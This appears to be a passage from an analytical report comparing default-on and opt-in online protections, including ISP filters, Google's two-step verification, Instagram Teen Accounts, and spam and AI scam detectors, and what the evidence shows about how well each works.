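Filter use among parents is a better measure of how many families had protection than the share of all customers. According to ISPreview's account of Ofcom's 2015 report, 26% of parents of children aged 5 to 15 used their broadband company's filter, up from 21% in 2014. The share had reached 37% by 2017, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Reveals UK Attitudes Toward Network Level Filtering by ISPs* (2017), and was about a third in a survey covered by ISPreview's *Over Half of UK Parents Aware of Network-Level ISP Content Filters* (2019).

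In March 2025, 40% of 622 British parents surveyed for Ipsos' *Online Safety* (2025) said they used, or had used, parental controls on their home wi-fi. This doesn't necessarily mean that use has grown since 2017, because Ipsos asked a different question and included parents of 16-year-olds. Surveys may also undercount filters that are switched on automatically, since parents who don't know that Sky has switched one on can't report having it. In 2015, only 57% of parents knew about the filters.

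Some homes without a filter had another form of protection. About half of the parents who didn't use the filters in 2015 preferred to talk to their children or supervise them in other ways, and four in ten trusted their children to be sensible.

It is less clear how well the filters worked. Ofcom's 2014 report described how the companies had introduced them but did not assess their effectiveness. In 2017, 21% of parents who used a filter thought their child could get around it, for example with software that hides which sites a person visits. Among children aged 12 to 15, 18% said they knew how to disable such filters and 6% said they had done so, though some who had may not have wanted to admit it.

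### The sites that filters wrongly blocked

Some filters blocked websites set up to help victims of sexual abuse and people who harm themselves. A filter that blocks self-harm as a category can easily make this mistake, because sites offering help use many of the same words as sites encouraging harm. The children who most needed these sites couldn't unblock them, because only the account holder could change the settings.

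Ofcom collected the companies' own figures on errors. Sky received an average of 110 customer reports a month, 27 of them about sites in the wrong category. Virgin reclassified sites after 13 of the 23 queries it received in roughly its first month. BT received eight requests from site owners and changed the category in six cases. TalkTalk said that only 5% of the reports it received were correct.

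These numbers probably understate the problem. People can't easily tell that a site they have never visited is in the wrong category, and a teenager may not want to ask a parent to report a blocked page about abuse. Site owners had no dedicated way to check whether a company's filter was blocking them, but they could ask by email. Most companies said they dealt with reports within one to three days.

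The Open Rights Group claimed that British companies were blocking one in five websites, including political and feminist blogs, according to Silicon UK's *Ofcom Reports On Successful Implementation Of ‘Porn Filters’*. Some of that blocking was intentional, so the figure is not an error rate. TechRadar's *New UK broadband customers rejecting Cameron's porn blocker* reported that BT's filter had 14 categories, including dating, alcohol and social networking, while Virgin's had six. A broad filter can block a lot of legal material even when it works as intended.

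Each mistake does more harm when filters are turned on automatically. If BT and Sky had both wrongly blocked the same charity's website in June 2015, the site would have been unavailable in at most 6% of BT's homes but in up to 40% of Sky's. The charity never agreed to the filter, and most of the households hadn't asked for it either. An agent that screens messages could do similar harm to an honest sender, who might never learn why nobody replied.

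Opposition came mainly from campaigners. The Open Rights Group argued that defaults undermined people's ability to choose, and built a website where anyone could check whether the filters blocked a particular address. Parents seemed less concerned about excessive blocking. In 2017, only 6% of parents who knew about the filters but didn't use them said this was because the filters blocked too much or got in the way. New European rules requiring internet providers to treat traffic equally also put Sky's default at legal risk. A government working group on wrongful blocking continued as part of a wider group on filters.

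## Google's automatic two-step verification and Instagram's Teen Accounts

Google and Instagram have each turned on protection for far more people than Sky did. In late 2021, Google added a second check at sign-in to more than 150 million accounts, and it later reported that break-ins to those accounts had halved. In September 2024, Instagram began moving all its teenage users into restricted accounts. Its owner, Meta, says that 97% of younger American teenagers have stayed in them. Unlike Google's figure, this one does not measure harm, and most of those teenagers could not change the setting on their own.

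### How Google enrolled 150 million people

Two-step verification requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. On Google, this is often a message on the user's phone that they tap to confirm they are signing in. A thief with the password can't get in from another computer without getting past that step.

Few people had chosen to turn on two-step verification themselves. Google had offered it since 2011, but in January 2018 one of its engineers, Grzegorz Milka, told a security conference that fewer than 10% of active accounts used it. In its transparency report for the second half of 2020, Twitter said that 2.3% of its active accounts used two-step verification.

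*Making sign-in safer and more convenient* (Mardini and Kim, 2021) announced that Google would enrol another 150 million people in two-step verification by the end of the year and require 2 million YouTube creators to turn it on. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported that Google had done both and had seen a 50% decrease in compromised accounts among those users. Kim advised everyone else to turn on two-step verification themselves, or Google would do it for them.

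The change caused little daily inconvenience. Hou (2021) explained in *Received a notification from Google about two-step verification* that people who had completed the second step on their own computer could choose to use only a password there afterward. The extra check would still stop anyone trying to sign in from a different computer.

The 50% figure is Google's own, and Kim's post gives no starting rate, time period or comparison group. Other security improvements or a change in attackers' behavior could explain some of the decrease. Google could have tested this by enrolling a random half of the eligible accounts first and comparing the two halves.

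Google also began with the people who were easiest to enrol, those who signed in regularly, used Google on their phones and had given a recovery phone number or email address. This was sensible, because people without a recovery option could lose access to their account if they lost their phone. But the result may not apply to the least prepared users, whom Google left out and who may also be more likely to have weak passwords or miss the signs of a break-in.

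The 150 million people newly enrolled were a small share of Google's users. According to Kim's post, billions of people use Google's products every day. If two billion of them had accounts, the new enrolments covered 7.5% of account holders. Halving break-ins in that group would prevent less than 4% of all break-ins, assuming every account faced the same risk.

Google told Hou in 2021 that it expected to require two-step verification from everyone eventually. It has since promoted passkeys too, which replace the password with a secret key stored on a device or in a password manager. The user unlocks the key with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. A passkey works only on the site that created it, so a fake login page can't capture it. In October 2023, Google made passkeys the default sign-in option for personal accounts, and in May 2024 it reported that more than 400 million accounts had used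 them. Users still have to agree to create one, so this is closer to a prompted choice than to automatic enrolment. Passkeys also make signing in faster, which gives people a reason to accept them even if they never think about security.

### Instagram before and after the default

Instagram first offered teenagers protective tools that they had to turn on themselves. Take a Break, launched in December 2021, suggests closing the app after a set time. Quiet Mode, launched in 2023, silences notifications at night. Usage was 1.8% for Take a Break and 8.7% for Quiet Mode, according to internal Meta documents reported in eNCA's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026). The documents came out in a trial in which four American states accused Meta of designing its platforms to addict children.

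When Take a Break launched, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote in a blog post that more than 90% of teens who set the reminders kept them on. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) describes how a lawyer for Colorado challenged him over this number because the post did not mention how few teens had turned the tool on. If 1.8% of teens tried it and 90% of those kept it, only about 1.6% of teens would have had a reminder running.

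Some employees had wanted a different default. George Volichenko, a former data scientist at Instagram, testified that the company refused to turn on such a tool automatically for younger teens, though reports differ on whether it was Take a Break or Quiet Mode. He said, "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*). Those metrics measure how long and how often people use Meta's products, and Meta earns more from ads when people stay longer.

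Mosseri explained the low use differently, telling the court that "most teens didn't want it," and denied that Instagram had stalled (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Both explanations could be true. Teenagers may not want an interruption, and Volichenko also said that Quiet Mode was hard to find in the app. Either way, Meta had a financial reason to leave the tools off, whereas Google lost little by making accounts harder to steal.

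Instagram changed its defaults for teenagers in September 2024, after the states had sued, by introducing Teen Accounts. It enrols everyone it identifies as a teenager under 18. The accounts are private unless the user changes that setting. They also limit who can send messages, filter sensitive content, prompt users to leave the app after 60 minutes and silence notifications from 10pm to 7am.

### A lock that few parents had the key to

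According to Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, 97% of Americans aged 13 to 15 have kept the restrictions on Instagram's Teen Accounts. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen any setting, so for them Teen Accounts are a locked default. Sky's customers, by contrast, could turn off their internet filter themselves, and about 70% kept some protection.

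The parent may also have to do some work. *Setting the scene* (Rodgers, 2025), a guide for parents that Meta paid for, explains that parents can allow a less strict content setting only if they have turned on supervision, an optional tool that links their account to the teenager's. Since the update that the guide describes, 16- and 17-year-olds have also needed permission to loosen that setting.

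Few families used Instagram's parental supervision before Teen Accounts. The best available figure is from anonymous sources, who told the Washington Post that fewer than 10% of teens on Instagram had it enabled by the end of 2022. Only a single-digit percentage of the parents using it had adjusted their child's settings, according to the same report, as quoted by Social Media Today. That means parents had adjusted settings for fewer than one in a hundred teens on Instagram.

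| Protection on Instagram | How it came on | Share of teens with it |
|---|---|---|
| Take a Break, before September 2024 | The teenager turned it on | 1.8% |
| Quiet Mode, before September 2024 | The teenager turned it on | 8.7% |
| Parental supervision, end of 2022 | The family set it up | Under 10% |
| Teen Account restrictions, ages 13–15 in the US | Automatically, with a lock | 97% stayed in them |

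Supervision has grown since then. Meta says the number of American teens in supervision more than doubled in a year (Mathur, 2026, *Meta gives parents more visibility into teens’ Instagram algorithms*). It did not give the share of teens who are supervised, and Mosseri could not recall in court whether Meta had ever published that figure.

The low use of supervision makes the 97% retention figure hard to interpret. If a tenth of families had supervision and nobody else could loosen the settings, the 3% of teenagers who left the restrictions would be 30% of those able to leave. The real proportion is unknown, and some parents may have turned on supervision just to grant a request. Still, the retention figure is weak evidence of how many teenagers or parents would choose these restrictions if changing them were easy.

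A legal settlement is now adding stronger restrictions for teenagers. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its products, while denying the allegations. The agreement covers 52 attorneys general from American states and territories. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6am for users under 18. Only a parent can lift either one.

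The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objects that families have to give up privacy to loosen these limits. Supervision shows parents who their child is connected to, who messages them and how long they spend on the apps. That could be dangerous for a teenager who doesn't have a safe relationship with their parents. The settlement also bars Meta from encouraging supervising parents to choose settings less strict than the default.

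Other parts of the settlement remain optional. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how, from December 2026, teenagers can replace Instagram's recommendations with a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow. Supervising parents can make this feed the default for their child. If uptake is no higher than it was for Take a Break, the option will affect very few teenagers, while the time limit will affect nearly all those whose age Instagram identifies correctly.

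### Whether the restrictions worked

Teenagers who stay in restricted accounts can still receive the messages and videos that those accounts should block. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) reports the results of tests for this problem by Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy.

The testers set up accounts as teenagers, parents and strangers, then tried to use or get around 47 of the 53 safety features Meta had announced. They rated 30 features red because they no longer existed or a user could evade them in under three minutes. Another 9 got yellow because they worked with serious limitations, and the remaining 8 got green because they worked as described.

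In March 2025, an adult account could send messages to a teenager who didn't follow it, four years after Meta announced that this would be impossible. Meta had fixed this by the second round of tests that summer, but Instagram still recommended adult strangers for teenagers to follow, and those adults could then write to them. A filter for offensive words, on by default, let through a message that insulted the recipient and told them to kill themselves. All eight features for limiting sensitive content got a red rating.

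The test did not measure how often real teenagers ran into these problems. Its rating system is also strict, because a tool that somebody could evade in two minutes would still help a teenager who never tried. That argument applies to a time limit, which mainly has to overcome the user's own habits, but much less to a rule against messages from strangers, since a predator has a strong incentive to get around it. Fairplay and the bereaved parents who wrote the foreword are campaigning for new laws, though Cybersecurity for Democracy does not endorse legislation.

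Meta rejected the findings. Jennifer Hanley, its North American head of safety policy, said teens in the accounts spent less time on the platforms, saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact, according to WTOP's *Meta expands teen accounts to Facebook and Messenger*. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) makes a similar claim, but reports a fall in time spent only for overnight use. It gives no figures for any of the three improvements, and such figures would be better evidence of protection than the 97%.

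In 2026, Meta cited an assessment it had requested from Alice, a company that tests online safety systems. Accounts with Instagram's default teen setting saw 68% less mature content than teenagers on a competitor's platform, and those with the stricter Limited Content setting saw 96% less, according to Help Net Security's *Meta adds stricter guardrails for teen feeds*. Alice also found some accounts that Instagram should have kept away from teenagers, and found that Instagram's rules on dangerous stunts left out "car surfing". Meta corrected both problems.

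This is some evidence that the content filters, which Meta had revised since Béjar's test, work. But the competitor may simply have been worse. A comparison with Instagram accounts that lacked the protections would have measured their effect more directly. The results also suggest that families have to choose the stronger protection themselves. For every 100 mature posts the competitor's users saw, Instagram's default users would see 32 and those with Limited Content would see 4.

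The settlement requires an independent auditor with access to Meta's internal data. Béjar wants independent measurement of the harm young people experience, as well as checks that Meta has introduced the promised features. The auditor might provide some of this, but Bansal and Hendrix quote a researcher who expects the reports to be confidential, in which case parents would not see them.

### Teenagers with adult accounts

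These protections don't apply to a teenager whom Instagram takes for an adult. For years, a child could avoid the restrictions by entering an earlier birth year. Meta now uses AI to look for teenagers who claim to be adults. *Meta Expands Instagram Teen Accounts, Uses Apple's Age Range Signal* (Hussain, 2026) reports that Meta is extending this detection worldwide and also uses age information from Apple in Australia.

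The settlement requires Meta to check every user's age in the states that signed it, and limits how many minors the checks may misclassify as adults. Within two years, Meta's own methods must misclassify no more than 5% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17. The limit for methods bought from other companies is 3% for the younger group. At the 5% limit, 95 out of 100 younger teens would get a Teen Account. If 97% of those teens kept it, about 92 would have its restrictions.

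The number could be lower, because the limits don't count teenagers who trick the check, for example by getting an older friend to take it. Meta must try to detect them separately. Stricter checks would catch more of them but would also put more adults in teen accounts. EFF points out that the settlement doesn't limit how often this happens to adults, though they can appeal. After 14 days, Meta must also treat new users who haven't had an age check as teenagers, even if they say they are adults.

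### What a manipulation filter could copy

Google's change was easy to accept because it required little effort. The second step mostly appears when somebody signs in on a new device, and the account owner knows whether they are the one signing in. If they are, they can confirm it with a tap. Nearly everyone also agrees that a stranger should not get into their email.

Teen Accounts burden their users more than two-step verification does, since they restrict things many teenagers want to do. Meta says the restrictions are not always popular with teens, but parents seem to like them more. In a survey Meta commissioned from Ipsos, 94% of American parents said Teen Accounts were helpful for parents. The restrictions could stay in place despite teenagers' dislike because someone else controlled whether they could be lifted.

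An AI that screens for manipulation could bother its users little if it stayed silent most of the time. The monitors tested so far interrupt too often for that, and their false alerts would be harder to dismiss than those from Google's sign-in prompts. People know whether they have just tried to sign in, but they would need the filter because they can't easily tell whether a new friend is lying to them.

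Fraud is a clear threat but persuasion in general is not, and a default filter that favored one side in political arguments would quickly provoke opposition. Like Google's two-step verification, a narrower filter could respond to a rare and well-defined event, such as a first payment to someone the user has met only online. It would interrupt few people, and most of them would understand why.

Scam victims could still override an AI filter that was on by default. In romance-baiting, the victim makes the payment willingly, so a filter that only asked for confirmation would usually get it. Two-step verification has this problem only occasionally. A scammer can sometimes talk an account's owner into approving a login, but most thieves who try a stolen password never speak to the owner. A lock could prevent the payment, as it keeps 14-year-olds in Teen Accounts, but most adults have no equivalent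 of a parent to control it. They would have to choose someone before they met the scammer, so the strongest form of the protection would again be opt-in.

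## Spam filters and AI scam detection

Nearly every email account has a filter that screens messages from strangers, and it is almost always on by default. Phone makers and phone companies now offer similar filters for texts and calls, some of which use AI models that can follow a whole conversation. The same company can turn some of these newer filters on by default and leave others off until the user finds the setting.

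### How email filtering reached almost everyone

One of the best-known early spam filters was a kind of user-side agent. In a 2002 essay, *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham described a filter that learned from one person's own mail which words were typical of spam. For each word, a filter of this kind compares how often the word appears in spam with how often it appears in legitimate mail. It then combines the ratios using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

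odds that a message is spam = starting odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. If "unclaimed" appears in 2% of spam and 0.05% of legitimate mail, it multiplies the odds by 40. If "Thursday" appears in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, it multiplies them by 0.1. A message with both words has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of being spam.

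Graham wanted everyone to have their own filter, partly because spammers would find it harder to get past millions of personal filters than one shared one. But email providers ended up doing most of the filtering. Their filters required no work from the user and could learn from millions of inboxes.

A modern email provider starts filtering before it accepts a message, by checking whether the sending server has a history of spam and whether the sender can prove that the message comes from the address it shows. Then a model scores the text, links and attachments, and the provider refuses the worst messages and puts other suspicious ones in a spam folder. When somebody clicks "report spam", the report helps train the filter for everybody else. A large provider can also impose rules on senders. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail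 accounts to keep spam reports below 0.3%.

By Google's own figures, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Even a much less effective filter would prevent a lot of harm if it covered as many users. People tolerate Gmail's filter because it rarely interrupts them. A wrongly filtered message goes to the spam folder, where the user can find it, whereas a warden's false alarm interrupts a conversation.

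The email provider chooses and runs the spam filter, and users can correct it only by moving messages into or out of the spam folder. The filter also checks most messages as they arrive, so it would miss a romance-baiting scam that opened with a harmless greeting.

### Google's different defaults for texts and calls

Google has built two detectors, both called Scam Detection, for scams that develop during a conversation. By default, the detector for text messages is on and the one for phone calls is off, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*.

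The text version is part of Google Messages, a texting app for Android phones. The app's older spam filter uses models on the phone to look for known spam patterns and sends any links to Google for checking. Scam Detection adds a model that keeps analysing a conversation with an unknown number as new messages arrive, so it can react when a friendly chat turns into a request for money or a suggestion to move to another app. The user sees a warning in the conversation and can dismiss it, or report and block the sender.

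In the call version, a model running on the phone analyses the conversation as it happens. If a caller asks for payment in gift cards to complete a delivery, for example, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and displays a warning. The user can end the call or tap "Not a scam".

Google says it leaves scam detection for calls off by default because it wants users to have control and because it considers call audio "more ephemeral" than messages, which phones already store. The distinction is reasonable, because people usually expect a spoken conversation to leave no record, while scanning a stored message reveals little that wasn't already on the phone. The software processes the audio without saving it or a transcript, and nothing leaves the phone. But users have to trust that this is true, and so does the person at the other end, who never chose the software.

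According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the other person on the call hears a beep at the start and every few minutes afterward. The beep would make the feature hard to turn on for everyone, because it would also sound on harmless calls, such as those from a plumber or a school. It may also help with laws that require everyone on a call to consent to recording or monitoring, although Google does not give this as a reason.

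Leaving the feature off by default protects privacy but greatly reduces the number of people who use it. To turn it on, a user has to open the phone app, find its settings and select Scam Detection. Google has not published the share of eligible users who do this. If it were 10%, the call version would have to be nine times as effective as one that ran for 90% of them to prevent the same share of losses. Asking users to choose after their first suspicious call might get more people to use the feature while keeping it off by default.

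Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes how Majik B., an IT professional in California, was talking to someone convincingly posing as his bank when his phone warned him. He hung up and found no suspicious charge in his banking app. Scam detection is off by default, so he or someone else must have turned it on. People who work with computers are probably much more likely than others to find such a setting.

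Both versions ignore people in the user's contacts, which protects privacy and avoids many false alarms. But a user who has been texting a scammer for three weeks, believing them to be a new friend, may well save their number. The checks would then stop just before the scammer brought up the trading platform.

### What the phone can run

The most capable versions use Gemini Nano, a language model small enough to run on a phone's own processor. Google also has smaller models for older phones, but Gemini Nano did better in the company's tests of the call version. Running the model on the phone therefore avoids a loss of privacy but limits the best protection to people with recent phones.

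In the United States, call detection works on Google's Pixel 6 and later models. It is also available in Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Spain, Italy, India, Japan, Singapore, Australia, Canada and Mexico, where it generally requires a Pixel 9 or later. The cheaper Pixel 9a and 10a have it only in the United States. The phone must be in a supported country and have a SIM card from one. In February 2026, Google began extending the feature to Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States.

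Text detection is more widely available. It started in English in the United States, Britain and Canada. Jetstream's *Google Messages Scam Detection Expands to Over 20 Countries* (2026) reports that it expanded that same month to more than 20 countries. Its languages include English, Arabic, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. A stronger version, based on Gemini's on-device model, is available only on the newest expensive phones in the three original countries. Google says this version is better at catching fake job offers and romance-baiting, which "don't present typical warning signs", but has not published how many it catches.

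Scammers often move their targets to encrypted chat apps, which Google Messages cannot scan. Google's third detector covers these apps by analysing message notifications. It is on by default on Pixel phones, according to Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone*. In March 2026 it worked only in English. It also gives no warnings while the user is in the chat app, so users may get none during the long, absorbing conversations in which they are most likely to be persuaded.

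### The October 2026 changes

In October 2026, Google announced Enhanced Protection, a stronger mode for Google Messages that users have to turn on. Li (2026) reported in *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams* that it began rolling out on October 23 alongside the existing Standard Protection.

The new mode sends some of the analysis to larger Gemini models in the cloud, which assess the context of a conversation with an unknown sender and what that sender seems to want. Google says it encrypts the data and that nobody, including its own staff, can see it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*). Enhanced Protection also gives users more time and information before they open links from strangers. On the Pixel 10, the Galaxy S26, Samsung's latest folding phones and other selected devices, Gemini Nano checks whether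 a link looks dangerous even if the site is too new to be on a blocklist (Simons, 2026, *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features*). Google is also extending the chat-notification warnings to phones from eight other makers, including Xiaomi, Motorola and Oppo.

Several of the other additions don't require the phone to understand a conversation at all:

- When somebody shares their screen, Android hides login fields and payment screens in the browser, as it already did in other apps.
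- If a scammer persuades a user to enter a code that forwards their calls, the phone displays a warning first. This stops the scammer from receiving one-time passwords by phone.
- When a caller claims to be from a participating bank, Android checks with the banking app whether the bank really made the call. If it didn't, the phone hangs up.

The bank check is the most interesting because it relies on a fact rather than a judgement about language, so a scammer with a perfect script and a cloned voice would still fail it. It also acts instead of giving a warning that the victim would have to believe. But it works only if the bank takes part, and it doesn't stop scammers who pose as a girlfriend or an investment adviser.

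Google made three changes to its Chrome browser in the same month, October. Chrome's Standard protection is on by default and warns about sites known to be dangerous. Enhanced protection also looks for new threats, but it has been opt-in since 2020. The changes apply only to Enhanced protection, according to Rijo (2026), in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*.

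Chrome now shows a milder warning for sites that resemble known scams but that Google is less sure about, and keeps the full-page red warning for sites Google considers dangerous. Google also moved its Gemini-based analysis of web pages from the user's device to its own servers. Chrome also checks for "ClickFix" scams, in which a page tells visitors to repair a fake fault by copying a command and running it on their computer. When a user copies a suspicious command, Chrome sends it to Google after removing personal information.

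| Protection | Default | Where the main analysis happens |
|---|---|---|
| Scam Detection for texts | On | On the phone |
| Scam Detection for chat notifications | On | On the phone |
| Scam Detection for calls | Off | On the phone |
| Enhanced Protection in Google Messages | Off | On the phone and in Google's cloud |
| Chrome Standard protection | On | Google checks a disguised part of the site's address against lists |
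| Chrome Enhanced protection | Off | On Google's servers |

Google mostly turns protection on by default when little private content leaves the device, and asks first when more does. In Chrome, for example, Enhanced mode sends Google the address of each site the user visits and a small sample of the page, according to Google's *Choose your Safe Browsing protection level in Chrome*. Standard mode sends full addresses and bits of page content only if a site does something suspicious. Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*, fairly describes Chrome's scam protection as both better and more intrusive. Google says that it sends page text to Gemini only when a site shows strong signs of a scam, and that it does not keep the text or train models on it.

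These defaults respect privacy, but they give the strongest protection only to people who go looking for it. Analysis on a server could otherwise have helped most with old and cheap devices, which can't run a good model themselves.

Chrome's Enhanced mode suggests that opt-in protection can reach many people. It had more than 1 billion users by February 2025 (Ackerman and Li, 2025, *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection*), and Google has published no newer count. Common estimates put the total number of Chrome users above three billion, so perhaps up to a third had turned it on. That is far more than the 10% of Google accounts that used two-step verification before automatic enrolment. Enhanced mode takes a click or two to turn on, with no installation and little effort afterwards, and Google has promoted it in Chrome and Gmail. An opt-in scam detector could presumably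 reach a similar share if it were already on the phone and its maker kept suggesting it, but most users would still not have turned it on.

### What the company figures measure

Google's claims about effectiveness are mostly based on counts of warnings or features. The company says Enhanced protection makes Chrome users ten times safer from scams than Standard protection does. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* that this figure compares the average number of safety warnings the two groups see. A warning prevents harm only if it is correct and the user heeds it. The new warnings about merely suspicious sites would count as added safety by this measure even if they were all false alarms.

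The company also says Android protects people from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That total includes everything Android blocked or flagged as a possible spam or scam, so it mixes nuisance calls with attempts to steal somebody's savings. It does not include the scams Android missed.

A survey by Google and the polling company YouGov of 5,100 people in the United States, India and Brazil in July and August 2025 comes closer to measuring what users experience. *How Android provides the most effective protection to keep you safe* (Farafonova, Pastor Nieto and Pareek, 2025) reports that Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to say they had received no scam texts in the previous week.

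The survey is weak evidence that AI scam detection works, partly because Google helped to run it and used it to promote Android. iPhone owners may also differ from Android users in income, age and how often scammers target them. The survey relies on people to recognise scam texts, so someone fooled by every scam text they received would count as having received none. The published result is a ratio without the underlying shares, so it could mean 32% of Android users against 20% of iPhone users, or 79% against 50%.

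A more basic problem is that Scam Detection for texts was then available only in the United States, Britain and Canada, while two thirds of the people surveyed lived in India or Brazil. Any real advantage in those two countries must have come from something else, such as the ordinary spam filter. Scam Detection also warns about messages after they arrive, so its users could still report receiving scam texts even if it worked perfectly.

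Farafonova and colleagues also cite two comparisons of phones by outside companies. In a comparison funded by Google, Leviathan Security Group gave the Pixel 10 Pro 31 out of 33 points for its security features and the iPhone 17 Pro 23.25. Counterpoint Research counted the areas in which each phone had AI-based protection. Neither comparison measured how much the features reduce the money owners lose to scams.

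No independent test seems to have measured how many scams Google's detectors catch, how often they are wrong or what users do after a warning. The experiments with wardens are somewhat encouraging about small on-device models, but they tested different software on paid volunteers. A bank could provide better evidence by comparing customers' fraud losses before and after the feature reached their phones, using customers in countries that don't have it yet as a control group.

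### Phone networks and call-screening apps in India

In India, a spam filter run by a phone company can be compared with an app that people install. Airtel, one of the country's largest mobile operators, introduced AI spam detection in September 2024 for its customers, who did not have to request it or download anything. The system analyzes each number's calling patterns, including how many calls it makes and how long they last, and labels suspicious callers on the recipient's screen. It works on any phone that can display the label, because the analysis takes place in the network.

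Airtel had counted 98.4 billion spam calls and 4.4 billion spam messages by September 2026, according to Business Standard's Hindi report *डिजिटल ठगी से बचाव* (2026). If the total covers the two years since launch, that is about 135 million calls a day. Airtel also reported blocking more than 1.62 million malicious links. The headline describes the calls as blocked, but a call that is only labelled as spam still rings, and the person receiving it decides whether to answer.

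Truecaller, a Swedish company, offers an app that identifies unknown callers, relying heavily on reports from its users. The company counted more than 450 million monthly users in 2025, most of them in India, and about 56 billion unwanted calls in 2024. The call figure is hard to compare with Airtel's because each company decides what counts as spam, but Truecaller's large user base shows that an opt-in tool can become very popular where nuisance calls are constant. Its users soon notice the benefit, as users of an ad blocker do, whereas users of a detector for rare investment scams would not.

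An app keeps working when its user changes phone companies, but it can only warn that user or block calls to their phone. An operator can disconnect the caller, which protects everyone, including people who have never heard of Truecaller. Kumar reports in *Trai Orders Telecom Firms To Act Against AI-Flagged Spammers Without Consumer Complaints* that TRAI, India's telecoms regulator, has ordered operators to act against callers identified by AI even if nobody has complained. Operators have to verify the sender's details and disconnect repeat offenders. Verification matters because a false alarm could cut off an honest business.

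Figures from TRAI, India's telecom regulator, are the closest thing to an outside check on these systems, though operators supply much of the underlying data. Operators flagged 24.4 billion suspected spam calls and texts in three months, or about 266 million a day, while complaints rose by 40%, according to Punjabi Jagran's *TRAI ਨੇ ਜਾਰੀ ਕੀਤੇ ਹੈਰਾਨ ਕਰਨ ਵਾਲੇ ਅੰਕੜੇ* (2026, in Punjabi). Operators received 1.085 million spam complaints from April to June 2026, and TRAI reported action against more than 183,000 phone lines and other telecom resources, according to Open Magazine's *TRAI's Crackdown on Spam Calls Intensifies* (2026).

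In November, the regulator reported fewer spam calls on the networks but more complaints, according to Business Standard's *Trai sees drop in spam calls on network* (2026). This could have several explanations. Some spammers may have given up, while an easier complaints process led more people to report the remaining spam. Or spammers may have learned to behave like ordinary callers, for example by making fewer calls from each number, so detectors counted fewer spam calls while annoyed customers complained more. Only an independent sample of what people received could distinguish these explanations.

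Network filters also can't catch every scam by collecting more data about phone numbers. A romance scammer who calls one person every evening looks like a friend in call records. To recognise the scam, the network would have to analyse what the caller says, which would raise the same privacy problem as Google's call detection on a much larger scale.

### Checkers that wait for a question

Another kind of protection works only when the user asks for it. Since the summer of 2026, the security company Norton has offered its scam checker, Norton Genie, inside Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Users can ask whether an email or online deal looks suspicious (Hale, 2026, *This new tool can let you ask Claude*). Google similarly lets Android users circle a message on the screen and get an assessment.

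These tools avoid much of the privacy problem because they receive only what the user chooses to show them. They should also produce far fewer false alarms per correct warning than an agent that watches every conversation, because people ask about messages that already seem odd. If a third of those messages were scams, a checker that caught every scam and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless messages would give about 50 correct warnings for every false one.

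The weakness is that the user must already be suspicious. The share of scams that an on-request checker stops is

share the user asks about × share the checker recognises × share of warnings the user heeds

Suppose a checker recognises 95% of scams and people heed 90% of its warnings, but they ask about only 10% of the scams that would otherwise fool them. The checker stops about 8.6% of those scams. A perfect checker would stop only 9%, so improving the AI would hardly help. Preinstalling the app on every phone wouldn't help much either, because the user still has to start each check.

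The messages people ask about are also the ones they were most likely to resist anyway. The man in Singapore had watched his "AI Robot" profits rise and had no obvious reason to ask a chatbot about them until he couldn't withdraw his money. A checker might have helped him at that point, if he had trusted it more than he trusted his son. On-request checkers are probably most useful for people who are unsure and have nobody to ask, and for relatives who want a second opinion before they raise the subject.

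### Why one-sided persuasion is harder to flag

All these systems depend on a scam involving a central lie. The caller does not work for the bank, the parcel does not exist, or the trading site will never pay out. A friendly conversation may hide the lie for weeks, but eventually the money disappears and the victim or the bank can report it. Developers can then label the messages as a scam and train a model on them. They can also test the model by counting the confirmed scams it misses.

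Lawful persuasion usually produces no such event. An insurance company's chatbot might tell a customer five true things about its policy and never mention that a competitor sells the same cover for a third less. The chatbot doesn't claim a false identity or set a fake deadline, and the customer receives what the company promised. A human salesperson could legally do the same in many situations. The customer might have decided differently with more information but may never find out, so there is nothing to report.

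None of the obvious warning signs would separate this conversation from a harmless one. Every message leaves something out, and charities and public health campaigns also use emotional language. The company doesn't hide its interest in making a sale, and the customer's agent can't see the instructions it would need to show bad intent. When Smith and colleagues had two researchers label manipulative tactics in chatbot replies by hand, the two agreed only moderately. Without agreed labels, developers can't train a reliable detector or measure how often an existing one is wrong.

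A user-side agent could still help the insurance customer by looking up other prices, without having to judge whether the chatbot was manipulative. This works better for products with prices and terms to compare than for political arguments, where people disagree about which omitted facts matter.

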